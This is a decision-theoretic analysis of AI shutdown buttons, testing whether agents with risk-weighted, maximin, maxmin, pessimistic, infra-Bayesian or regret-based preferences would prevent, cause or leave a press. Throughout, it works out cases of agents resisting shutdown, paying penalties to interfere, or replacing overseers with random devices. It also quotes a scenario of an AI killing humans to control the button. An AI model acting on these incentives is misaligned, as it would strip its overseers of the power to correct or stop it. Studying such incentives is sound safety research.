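In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used Quiggin's idea to repair their earlier theory, which had adjusted each probability separately. In the new version, cumulative prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. They weight a gain by the chance of doing at least that well, and a loss by the chance of doing at least that badly.

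Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 but a 95% chance at only $78. For losses of $100, the corresponding figures were $8 and $84. The students thus tended to gamble on unlikely gains and against likely losses, and to play safe otherwise. This weighting function fitted their choices well:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

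The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 5.5%, and a 99% chance gets only 91%. The graph of weight against probability is an inverted S, steep at both ends and flatter in the middle.

The pattern also appears when people have to judge the probabilities themselves, as an agent often will when guessing whether someone will press its button. Tversky and Kahneman offered 156 money managers a choice between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Of the managers, 68% took the sure amount. When both options were changed to pay nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, 77% took the bet. As in the Allais paradox, removing a payment common to both options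 changed many people's choices.

### A favourite chance of shutdown

The shutdown-button argument for a convex r reverses when r is concave. If t is again the chance that the button is not pressed, the value of the mixture is a concave function of t. Leave is therefore worth at least a weighted average of Prevent and Cause, so it cannot be worse than both.

Wang and Wu (2022) discuss the general relationship in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, building on a theorem of Peter Wakker's. If r is strictly increasing, an agent never ranks a mixture above both its parts if and only if r is convex. Changing the signs shows that it never ranks a mixture below both its parts if and only if r is concave. Betweenness requires both conditions, so r must be linear, and among these agents only expected utility maximizers satisfy Better Chances for all lotteries.

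To see a preference for a middle chance, reverse the odds in the test lottery. Shutting down is still worth 0, but carrying on now yields +10 with probability 0.2 and −10 with probability 0.8. With r(x) = √x, an action is worth

−10 + 10√(1 − 0.8t) + 10√(0.2t).

| Chance of a press | Expected utility | Value with square-root weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.00 | −1.06 |
| 10% | −5.40 | −0.47 |
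| 50% | −3.00 | 0.91 |
| 70% | −1.80 | 1.17 |
| 75% | −1.50 | 1.18 |
| 90% | −0.60 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent prefers shutting down to carrying on, but it prefers a 75% chance of a press to either because it gives extra weight to the small chance of a good outcome. With a 75% chance of a press, the chance of +10 is only 5%, but the agent gives it a weight of 22%.

In the first test state, where the chances of a press are 10%, 50% and 90%, this agent chooses Cause. In the second, where they are 50%, 70% and 100%, it chooses Leave. An expected utility maximizer would choose Cause in both. If Leave gave a 98% chance of a press and Prevent lowered it to 75%, the square-root agent would resist shutdown even though it prefers shutdown to carrying on, because Prevent is worth 1.18 to it, compared with 0.55 for Leave.

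The chance of a press that the agent most prefers depends on p, the probability that carrying on succeeds. Setting the slope of the value to zero gives t = p/(1 − p). When p is 50% or more, the value rises all the way to t = 1, so the agent prefers no chance of a press.

| Chance of success | Value of carrying on | Favourite chance of a press | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.68 | 89% | Cause | Leave |
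| 20% | −1.06 | 75% | Cause | Leave |
| 30% | 0.95 | 57% | Leave | Prevent |
| 40% | 2.65 | 33% | Leave | Prevent |
| 50% | 4.14 | 0% | Prevent | Prevent |
| 80% (the original test lottery) | 7.89 | 0% | Prevent | Prevent |

So a designer can't choose one ordinary chance of a button press that will suit the agent on every task. An agent that leaves the button alone on one task may interfere with it on the next because the agent's chance of success has changed.

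In an online discussion of his theorems, Thornley remarked that nearly every decision theory that people endorse and that violates independence also violates the shifting condition. This rule violates it too. With a 20% chance of success, the agent is indifferent between carrying on and a sure −1.06. Yet if each option is instead given a 50% chance, with a 50% chance of 0, the agent values the gamble on carrying on at 0.91 and the gamble on −1.06 at −0.31. But the agent can choose Leave because the rule violates Better Chances, not because it violates the shifting condition.

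### What S-shaped weighting adds

An S-shaped function is neither convex nor concave, so by the result that Wang and Wu discuss, a rank-dependent agent with one will rank some mixtures above both their parts and others below both. Cumulative prospect theory can produce both effects with the same button.

Take the original test lottery, with an 80% chance of success, and let shutdown be the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate is that losses count 2.25 times as much as equal gains. If the gain counts as 10, the loss then counts as −22.5, and an action is worth

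10w⁺(0.8t) − 22.5w⁻(0.2t),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the fitted weighting functions for gains and losses.

| Chance of a press | Value under cumulative prospect theory |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 50% | −0.13 |
| 70% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

As the probability of a press increases, the value falls until about 35%, rises until about 94%, and then drops to 0. The agent slightly prefers carrying on to shutting down, but chooses Cause in the first state and Leave in the second. If Prevent could block the press completely in the first state, the agent would choose Prevent over Cause by a margin of about 0.03.

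The differences are small because the heavier weight on losses nearly cancels the good odds, so the curvature of the weighting functions determines the choice. Without the extra weight on losses, the agent would choose Prevent in both states. The estimates come from small sums of money and a few dozen gambles, so the table is not a forecast of what a person would do. It illustrates how irregular the incentives can become when an agent overweights both extremes.

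The agent's choice also depends on its reference point. If it takes success for granted, so that +10 is its reference point and shutdown counts as a loss, it chooses Prevent in both states, even though the outcomes and their probabilities have not changed. Tversky and Kahneman list such framing effects among the main ways in which people depart from the standard theory, but their own theory does not formally explain how people settle on a frame. A designer who wanted to predict how such an agent would behave at its button would need to know how it frames its situation.

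### Is an agent with a favourite chance shutdownable?

In the same online discussion, a commenter objected to treating manipulation as a change in the chance that the button is pressed. The commenter argued that an AI that had to keep this chance fixed would probably begin by killing all humans, because their reactions disturb the chance most. It could then replace them with a more reliable button-presser, such as a random number generator. People want to preserve their ability to press the button when things go wrong, and no single probability expresses that.

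Thornley agreed that keeping the chance of shutdown constant would be a bad aim in general. He replied that his First Theorem concerns only states in which the agent can affect nothing but the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. In those states he wants the agent to have no preference among the available actions, because an agent with a preference would resist attempts to shut it down.

The square-root agent complicates this reply because it prefers Leave in the second test state. For that one choice, this is safer than having no preference, since an agent without one might pick Prevent at random. Thornley's aim is still better overall because it does not depend on the numbers. The square-root agent leaves the button alone only when human control happens to produce a probability of a press at which it prefers Leave.

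The commenter's warning applies more directly to this agent than to the one Thornley wants. With a 20% chance of success, a random device that pressed the button 75% of the time would be worth 1.18 to the agent. Overseers who were 98% likely to press it would be worth 0.55, and overseers who were 20% likely to press it would be worth 0. The agent would gain by replacing either group with the device.

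That comparison assumes that the overseers' decision gives no information about how carrying on would turn out. If they instead pressed the button exactly when carrying on would end badly, the agent would get +10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, which it values at 4.47. No random device could match that, so an agent that trusted its overseers' judgement would have a strong reason to keep them. This reason is absent in a shutdown-influencing state, because the agent's choice there can't affect what carrying on is like if the button isn't pressed.

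The agent leaves the button alone in fewer cases when it has more control over it. If Prevent and Cause each move the chance of a press by 20 percentage points, the agent chooses Leave whenever the chance would otherwise be between about 64% and 84%. If the agent can also move the chance by any smaller amount, it chooses Leave only when the chance would otherwise be exactly 75%.

Randomizing between actions can provide this finer control. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models people who deliberately randomize because they prefer a mixture of the options to any single one. In the second test state, the square-root agent could choose Cause with probability 1/6 and Leave otherwise, which would raise the chance of a press from 70% to 75% and the value from 1.17 to 1.18. But the agent would have to let a device carry out the result, because if the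 draw came out as Cause, the agent would prefer to switch back to Leave.

A small penalty for interfering can outweigh such small gains. If any interference lowered every outcome by 0.1, the agent would choose Leave whenever the chance of a press after Leave was between about 60% and 87%, however finely it could adjust that chance. Outside this range, the penalty may not be enough to prevent interference. For example, if the chance of a press after Leave were 10%, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 1.65 to raise the chance to 75%.

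An agent that ranks lotteries by their median outcome comes closer to what Thornley wants, but again only in some states. Its rule is also rank-dependent, with an r that jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability of one half, so it ignores extreme outcomes. In the second test state with the original lottery, the median outcome is 0 after every action, so the agent has no preference among them, and any penalty for interfering would make it choose Leave. In the first state, the median is +10 after Prevent and 0 after the other actions, so the agent would accept a penalty of almost 10 on every outcome to prevent a press.

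### When carrying on is always better

An agent prefers an intermediate chance of shutdown only if continuing might turn out worse than shutdown. If every outcome of continuing is better than shutdown, Prevent stochastically dominates the other actions, so a rank-dependent agent with a strictly increasing r chooses it. An agent that follows cumulative prospect theory also chooses it, because that theory respects stochastic dominance.

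Suppose, for example, that the bad outcome of carrying on is +2 instead of −10, and success still has a probability of 0.2. With square-root weighting, the value of an action is

2√t + 8√(0.2t) ≈ 5.58√t.

This is still concave, but it rises all the way to t = 1, so it has no peak in the middle. Prevent, Leave and Cause are worth 5.29, 3.94 and 1.76 in the first state, and 3.94, 3.06 and 0 in the second.

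The square-root curve is steepest where t is small, so this agent will accept the largest penalty to resist shutdown when shutdown is almost certain. It would accept a penalty of up to 2.18 on every outcome to lower the chance of a press from 90% to 50%, but only up to 1.35 to lower it from 50% to 10%. An expected utility maximizer would accept up to 1.44 in either case.

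## Agents that judge each option by its worst case

A very cautious agent might judge each option only by its worst possible outcome. This rule, called maximin, goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It is the most cautious case of Buchak's theory, in which the risk function is 0 for every probability below 1, so an improvement counts only if it is certain.

A milder rule, maxmin expected utility, suits an agent that is unsure of the probabilities. The agent calculates an option's expected utility under every probability distribution it considers possible and judges the option by the lowest result. Several designs for safer AI use some form of this rule.

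### Plain maximin and the theorem's conditions

Philosophers mostly discuss maximin as a strategy for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. In *Minimizing Maximin*, Hubin calls this kind of choice perhaps the most controversial area of decision theory. An agent deciding what to do about its shutdown button does have probabilities. If it uses maximin anyway, it values a lottery at the utility of the worst outcome with a probability above zero, and otherwise ignores the probabilities.

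The agent scores each lottery by its worst outcome, and the score depends only on that lottery, so the agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. It also satisfies the shifting condition. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, their worst outcomes are equally bad, so moving probability from one to the other, while a third lottery Z keeps its share, leaves the mixture's worst outcome equally bad. This holds even if all the probability of one moves to the other, so the agent also satisfies the stronger substitution axiom.

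The agent doesn't maximize expected utility, so by Herstein and Milnor's result it must lack continuity. It ranks a sure 0 between a sure +10 and a sure −10. Continuity would require it to prefer a gamble between +10 and −10 to the sure 0 if the chance of −10 is small enough. But the agent values every such gamble at −10, even if the chance of −10 is one in a trillion.

This agent also violates Better Chances. Suppose it prefers X to Y. A lottery with a 99% chance of X and a 1% chance of Y has the same worst outcome as one with the percentages reversed, so the agent is indifferent between them. The lottery's value rises only when the chance of X reaches 100%. But raising the chance of X never lowers the value, so the agent satisfies Monotonicity, the weaker principle in Thorstad's restatement of the First Theorem. The agent illustrates why that principle is not enough.

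### What a maximin agent does at its button

In the test lottery, carrying on could lead to −10, while shutting down is worth 0. The agent therefore prefers shutting down.

| | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state (10%, 50%, 90% chance of a press) | −10 | −10 | −10 | no preference |
| Second state (50%, 70%, 100% chance of a press) | −10 | −10 | 0 | Cause |

In the first state, the bad outcome is possible whatever the agent does, so the agent has no preference among the three actions. In the second state, Cause rules out the bad outcome, so the agent would choose Cause even with a penalty of almost 10 on every outcome.

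Now suppose that carrying on is worth 10 for certain and shutting down is still worth 0. If the chance of a press is one in a billion after Leave and zero after Prevent, the maximin agent values Leave at 0 and Prevent at 10. It would give up almost 10 units to remove the risk, while an expected utility maximizer would give up at most a hundred-millionth of a unit. But if Prevent only cuts the chance of a press from 99% to one in a trillion, the maximin agent would give up nothing for it, because a press is still possible, while the expected utility maximizer would give up as much as 9.9 units.

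In this example, Prevent stochastically dominates the other actions. A maximin agent never prefers a dominated option, but it may be indifferent between that option and the one that dominates it.

The agent therefore has a reason to interfere only when it can guarantee a press or rule one out. If Thornley is right that a competent agent never treats a trajectory length as impossible, a competent maximin agent never believes it can do either. It would then have no preference between its actions at any button where they affect only the chance of a press.

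### Breaking the tie

An indifferent agent may still interfere with the button. If it breaks ties at random, it picks Prevent a third of the time in the first test state, and most principled tie-breaking rules reintroduce manipulation.

Leximin, the best-known refinement of maximin, compares the worst outcomes first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on (Gray, *Harsanyi and Rawls*, lecture slides). For lotteries, the result depends on how the agent lists the outcomes. If it lists each level of utility once, all three actions in the first test state give −10, 0 and +10, so the tie remains. If it instead treats each lottery as 100 equally likely tickets, the number worth −10 is 18 after Prevent, 10 after Leave and 2 after Cause. The third-worst ticket is then worth 0 after Cause and −10 after the other actions, so the agent chooses Cause.

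An agent that counts tickets in this way satisfies Better Chances, because any increase in the chance of the better lottery improves the list at the first place where the two lotteries differ. The First Theorem therefore applies in full. For example, if carrying on is worth a sure 10, the agent chooses Prevent even if that lowers the chance of a press by only a billionth.

If the agent instead settles ties by expected utility, it still prefers shutting down to carrying on, because it compares worst cases first. In the first test state, however, the worst cases are equal and Prevent has the highest expected utility, so the agent prevents a press it would have welcomed if the press were certain. In the second state, it chooses Cause.

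A small penalty for interfering looks more promising. If either kind of manipulation lowers every outcome by 0.001, the worst case is −10 after Leave and −10.001 after Prevent or Cause, so the agent chooses Leave in the first state. But the penalty breaks the tie only if it lowers the worst outcome. If Prevent only lowers the value of success from 10 to 9, the tie remains. And if the extra time gained by Prevent lets the agent raise its worst case to −9.999, it chooses Prevent, even if every other outcome becomes much worse.

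The indifference also requires the agent's caution to be absolute. With Buchak's rule and a risk function of x¹⁰⁰, which hardly differs from maximin for most purposes, Prevent and Leave are both worth about −10 in the first state, but Cause is worth −8.67. The agent also chooses Cause with every other large but finite exponent. A developer who tried to train a maximin agent and came very close would probably end up with an agent that seeks shutdown.

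### When every action could end in disaster

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin would lead to absurd decisions in ordinary life. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job would mean flying there at once, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Maximin favours the tedious job however small that chance is.

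His example treats the chance of dying in New York as zero. If that chance is above zero, the worst outcome is death either way, and maximin ranks the two options equally. A maximin agent that never treats any outcome as impossible is always in this position. For example, a fact-finding agent might discover nothing and cause an accident whether it searches an archive or sits idle, so it has no preference between the two.

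Small penalties for acting make this worse. If searching uses a little energy and so makes every outcome slightly worse, the agent sits idle. A penalty just large enough to keep it away from its shutdown button would also keep it from working. A designer cannot easily solve this by penalizing only the button, since the agent would still have no reason to do anything else.

One remedy is for the agent to ignore the worst outcomes up to some total probability, say 5%, and judge each action by the worst of the rest. This makes the agent useful again but also gives it reasons to interfere. In the first test state, the chance of −10 is 18% after Prevent, 10% after Leave and 2% after Cause. With a 5% limit, the agent ignores the 2% chance, so it values Cause at 0 and the other actions at −10, and chooses Cause. With a 15% limit, Leave is also worth 0, and the agent is indifferent between Leave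 and Cause. If carrying on is worth a sure 10, an agent with the 15% limit chooses Prevent, because it ignores the 10% chance of a press that remains. It would give up almost 10 in utility to be able to choose Prevent.

### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't discard probabilities that the agent knows. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed the rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* to explain an experiment described by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B also contains 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn tend to be indifferent between the colours, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B fits these choices, because red and black would each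 need less than an even chance, and their chances must add up to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability. They consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = the minimum, over all probabilities p in the set C, of the expected utility of f under p.

If someone thinks that between 30% and 70% of the balls in urn B are black, and utility equals dollars, either bet on urn B is worth 30 and either bet on urn A is worth 50. If the set C contained every possible probability, the agent would again judge a bet by its worst outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore connect their rule to Wald's, and note that they mean his original criterion, not the regret-based version that Leonard Savage later suggested.

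Two of the rule's axioms matter most when the agent has a shutdown button. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same constant option leaves their ranking unchanged. Full independence would require this for any third option, constant or not. Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it finds a mixture of them at least as good as either.

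Thornley's framework gives the agent one probability for each trajectory, so his theorem does not strictly cover an agent with a set of them. Its conclusion still holds when shutting down has a known value and the agent knows the chances of a press. Let s be the value of shutting down and u the lowest expected utility of carrying on. An action with press chance r is worth

V(r) = rs + (1 − r)u.

The probability that minimizes the value of carrying on also minimizes the value of every mixture of carrying on with a fixed s. The worst-case value of a mixture is therefore a weighted average of s and the worst-case value of carrying on, so it is linear in r, as under expected utility. The agent chooses Prevent if u is greater than s, and Cause if u is smaller.

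In the test lottery, suppose the agent knows only that its chance of success is at least some minimum. Its choice in the first test state depends on that minimum:

| Lowest chance of success | Value of carrying on | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Prevent |
| 70% | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | Prevent |
| 60% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Prevent |
| 50% | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no preference |
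| 40% | −2 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | Cause |

This agent makes the same choice in the second state, so it does not switch between preventing and causing a press as a risk-weighted agent can. As its doubt about its prospects grows, it would give up less to prevent a press, and eventually it has a reason to cause one.

A request to shut down could have the same effect. Thorstad argues that such a request is credible evidence that carrying on risks catastrophe, and that many agents would respond by seeking shutdown. If a request widened this agent's range for its chance of success from 60–90% to 40–90%, it would switch from Prevent to Cause. A plain maximin agent would not respond, because it already considered the catastrophe possible.

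*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this rule to agents with gaps in their preferences by deriving two rankings from one set of probabilities. Under the first, an agent weakly prefers an option only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. The second is Gilboa and Schmeidler's ranking by minimum expected utility. If the chance of success is between 40% and 90%, the expected utility of carrying on is between −2 and 8. An agent that uses the first ranking has a gap between carrying on and shutting down, so the First Theorem gives it no reason to interfere. An agent that uses the second has the same beliefs but chooses Cause. Completing the ranking therefore affects shutdown behavior more than the uncertainty does.

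### Hedging between shutdown and carrying on

The calculation changes if the value of shutting down is uncertain too. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its instructions contain a serious error. Shutting down is worth 10 if there is an error and 0 if there isn't. Carrying on is worth 0 if there is an error and 10 if there isn't. The agent knows only that the probability of an error is between 20% and 80%.

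Shutting down is then worth 2 in the worst case, and so is carrying on. Mixtures of the two are worth more:

| Chance of a press | Expected utility if E has probability 20% | Expected utility if E has probability 80% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

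With an even chance of a press, there is an even chance that E turns out in the agent's favour, whatever the probability of E. Similarly, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name for urn B has an even chance of winning, however many balls are black. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores this kind of hedging.

In the first test state, the agent chooses Leave and would need more than 2.4 units of compensation to do anything else. In the second, it chooses Prevent, which lowers the chance of a press to 50%, and would accept a penalty of up to 1.2 units to do so. Like the square-root agent, it prefers a particular chance of shutdown.

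A slight change to the example gives a direct exception to the First Theorem's conclusion. If shutting down is worth 11 when there is an error, the agent values shutting down at 2.2 and carrying on at 2, so it prefers that the button be pressed. According to the theorem, it should then choose Cause, but it chooses Leave in the first state and Prevent in the second. Prevent, Leave and Cause are worth 2.68, 5.10 and 2.78 in the first state, and 5.10, 3.94 and 2.20 in the second.

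These results assume that a press is unrelated to E. Overseers who can recognize an error are far more valuable to this agent than a coin. If they decide correctly 90% of the time, both when there is an error and when there isn't, leaving the button to them is worth 9 for every probability of E, so the agent should keep them in control even if it doesn't know how likely an error is. As with the square-root agent, a shutdown-influencing state excludes this reason for leaving the button alone.

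Ignorance about the overseers themselves has the opposite effect. In the original test lottery, carrying on has an expected utility of 6. If the agent thinks the chance of a press after Leave is anywhere from 30% to 70%, it values Leave at 1.8. A random device that pressed the button exactly half the time would be worth 3, so the agent would give up as much as 1.2 in utility to install it. If the odds of success were reversed and carrying on were worth −6, the agent would still value the device 1.2 above Leave, so it dislikes not knowing the chance of a press whether or not it wants the button pressed.

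Hedging works only if the agent takes the worst case over the whole plan. The agent could instead wait until it knows whether a press has occurred, take the worst case then, and average the two results. In the example with equal prizes, it would get 2 either way, so every action would be worth 2. In the example with a prize of 11, an action would be worth 2 + 0.2r, and the agent would choose Cause. Removing the incentive to hedge in this way restores Better Chances, and therefore the manipulation that the First Theorem predicts.

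### Pessimistic agents that respect precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents the most developed AI design of this kind. Its reinforcement learning agent has a large collection of world models and updates each model's weight as evidence comes in. At every step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β of the total, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to a set of models that changes as the agent learns.

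Since pessimism discourages the agent from experimenting, it can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose its next action. It does so when following the mentor seems likely to bring much more reward, and whenever its own best plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor takes the action that causes it. Nobody has to tell the agent which events to avoid. The proof uses a doomed copy of the true model, which makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as the event has not occurred, no evidence can count against the copy. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models that the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore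 chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability of this good behaviour is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the agent's initial weight on the true model and c is the weight of the doomed copy relative to it.

Interfering with a shutdown button could be such an event. Rewards in this design run from 0 to 1, so suppose that carrying on is worth 0.8 and shutting down is worth 0. In the first test state, Prevent would be worth 0.72 and Leave 0.4. But if nothing has ever interfered with the button, Prevent is worth 0 in the doomed copy and Leave is worth 0.4, so the agent chooses Leave. If a press were certain after Leave, both actions would be worth 0 and the agent would call the mentor.

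With this approach, developers would not need to define manipulation, which addresses Thornley's doubt that training could produce a general enough aversion to it. Cohen and Hutter also derive a corollary they call "change is useless". With high probability, the agent sees no plan in which causing an unprecedented event helps it get reward, so it lacks the usual motive for resisting shutdown.

The First Theorem still holds for this agent. If manipulation changed only the chance of a press in all of its models, and shutting down had a known value, the agent would choose Prevent or Cause as in the earlier table. It leaves the button alone because at least one of its models predicts that interference will have terrible consequences of its own. A sufficiently pessimistic agent believes it is in one of Thornley's states only if someone has already interfered with the button.

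A harmless precedent therefore weakens the agent's reluctance to disable the button. If the mentor once disables the button for maintenance and nothing bad follows, the evidence refutes the doomed copy for that event. The agent may still avoid a more specific event, such as disabling the button while someone is reaching for it. But the doomed copy for a more complicated event will usually have a smaller weight, so the agent needs a higher β to consider it. Developers would want the agent's history to include many presses of the button and no interference with it.

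Cohen and Hutter make a related but informal argument about agents that seize control of their own reward. An agent may consider one model in which reward depends on a number typed at a keyboard and another in which it depends on whether the operators are satisfied. An ordinary agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would judge the takeover by the second model, which predicts little reward for it. Cohen and Hutter present this as a motivation for pessimism, not as a settled result. The argument applies equally to preventing shutdown, since operators who wanted to press the button would not be satisfied if the agent stopped them.

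This form of caution reduces usefulness much less than plain maximin does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads earns 1 and tails only ½, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. By contrast, they cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

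The guarantees assume that the true model is in the agent's collection, and the agent's plans are computable only when that collection is very simple. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to a more familiar method, which penalizes an agent for departing from a model that imitates a trusted human. A pessimistic imitator rules out any action that the human might never take, not just those it knows the human would never take. Sometimes it approves no action, and the agent must ask for help. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. For shutdown, this need is partly an advantage, because an agent that often needs its overseers has less reason to shut them out.

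### Infra-Bayesian agents

Cohen and Hutter's assumption about the true model is hard to satisfy, because the world contains the agent itself and other agents at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is meant to avoid this assumption. The agent works with partial descriptions of the world and plans for the worst case consistent with them.

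*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for simple problems in which the agent's surroundings do not change from one choice to the next. The agent averages over possibilities when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities, and otherwise judges each option by the worst possibility. In a test where it lacked such grounds, its worst results were closer to the best achievable reward than those of conventional learning agents.

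An agent that follows this rule would respond to a shutdown button much like the maxmin agents above. If it has definite probabilities for a press and shutting down has a known value, it manipulates the button. If it is deeply unsure whether shutting down or carrying on is better, it hedges. The theory differs by including a method of learning from observations that keeps the agent to its original plan after it hedges.

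Take the example with equal prizes and an even chance of a press. Suppose no press occurs, and someone then offers the agent a sure 3 in place of the uncertain results of carrying on. An agent that forgets the branch it did not reach values carrying on at 2 and accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what the other branch would have contributed to the plan:

| | E has probability 20% | E has probability 80% | Worst case |
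|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the pressed branch | 1.0 | 4.0 | |
| Total if the agent carries on | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total if it accepts the sure 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The agent refuses the offer because accepting would undo the hedge. It would be easier to predict than an agent that changes its mind, but it would have just as strong a reason to seek a particular probability of the button being pressed.

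Infra-Bayesian agents may also account for people who predict their behaviour. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. The agent learned to take only the closed box. Overseers might act like the predictor by refusing to deploy any agent they expect to interfere with its shutdown button. If not being deployed is worth 0 and the overseers predict perfectly, a policy of choosing Prevent in the first test state is worth 0 and a policy of choosing Leave is worth 3. An agent that compares whole policies would therefore choose Leave, but an agent that was already running and considered only its next action would still choose Prevent.

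Such agents can plan for the worst case without becoming passive. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies algorithms whose total reward stays close to the best worst-case level for every partial description of the environment they consider. If the environment turns out to be harmless, their average reward is at least about what the most favourable accurate description guarantees. An agent that learned that its work was safe would therefore value continuing more highly. If the value of shutting down were known, the agent would also give up more to prevent a press of the shutdown button.

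## Agents that minimize regret

Under expected utility, Buchak's rule and maximin, an option's value depends only on its own possible results. A regret-minimizing agent also considers what it could have had by choosing differently, so its preference between two options can depend on what else is available. It can therefore violate Option Set Independence, which all three of Thornley's theorems assume, and some versions of regret minimization also violate Transitivity. Thorstad mentions that Amartya Sen challenged Option Set Independence as a requirement on choice. Violating Option Set Independence does not by itself keep an agent from interfering with its shutdown button.

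### Two rules based on regret

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The rule starts from a list of "states of nature", the ways the world might be for all the agent knows. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) defines an option's regret in a state as the utility of the best available option in that state minus the option's own utility. The agent picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. It ignores states it considers impossible but otherwise does not use probabilities.

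Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, does use probabilities. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* suggests that people depart from expected utility because money does not fully describe what they get. Someone who learns that another option would have paid more may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money to avoid it. In a common form of the theory, an agent prefers A to B if

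p₁Q(a₁ − b₁) + p₂Q(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0,

where a₁ and b₁ are the utilities of A and B in the first state, and p₁ is that state's probability. Q treats gains and losses symmetrically but grows faster than in proportion, so one large regret outweighs several small ones with the same total. If Q(x) = x, the rule is expected utility. The examples below use the cubic function Q(x) = x³.

An agent that minimizes average regret would choose the same option as one that maximizes expected utility. An option's average regret is the average utility of the best option in each state minus the option's own expected utility, and the first of these is the same for every option.

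### Matching up the results

Both rules compare options state by state, and lotteries alone don't contain that information. Thornley notes that the "states" in his framework are situations of the environment at a given time, not states of nature. To see what is missing, take three options and three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
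| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All three options are the same lottery, with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. But A is better than B by 2 in one state and worse by 1 in the other two. The cubes of these differences are 8, −1 and −1, so the cubic agent prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic it prefers B to C and C to A, which violates Transitivity.

For a shutdown button, we therefore have to specify what the human would do after each action and how carrying on would turn out. A natural assumption is that carrying on would turn out the same way after every action, and that the action affects only how readily the human presses the button. A human who presses despite Prevent would also have pressed after Leave, and one who presses after Leave would also have pressed after Cause. We call such results matched.

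With matched results, regret theory leads to the same conclusion as the First Theorem. Prevent and Leave differ only in states where Prevent stops a press, so that Prevent gives the result of carrying on and Leave gives shutdown. Leave and Cause differ only in states where only Cause brings about a press, so that Leave gives the result of carrying on and Cause gives shutdown. If s is the value of shutting down and u is the value of carrying on, both comparisons depend only on the sign of the average of Q(u − s). The agent prefers Prevent to Leave and Leave to Cause if the average is positive, and the order reverses if it is negative. No cycle arises, and Leave is never strictly best.

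For the test lottery, the average cube is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600, so the cubic agent chooses Prevent in both test states. It can still differ from an expected utility maximizer about whether to prevent or cause shutdown. If carrying on yields +2 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, its expected utility is 1.4, but the average cube is −42.4. The cubic agent chooses Cause because the rare loss would bring by far the largest regret.

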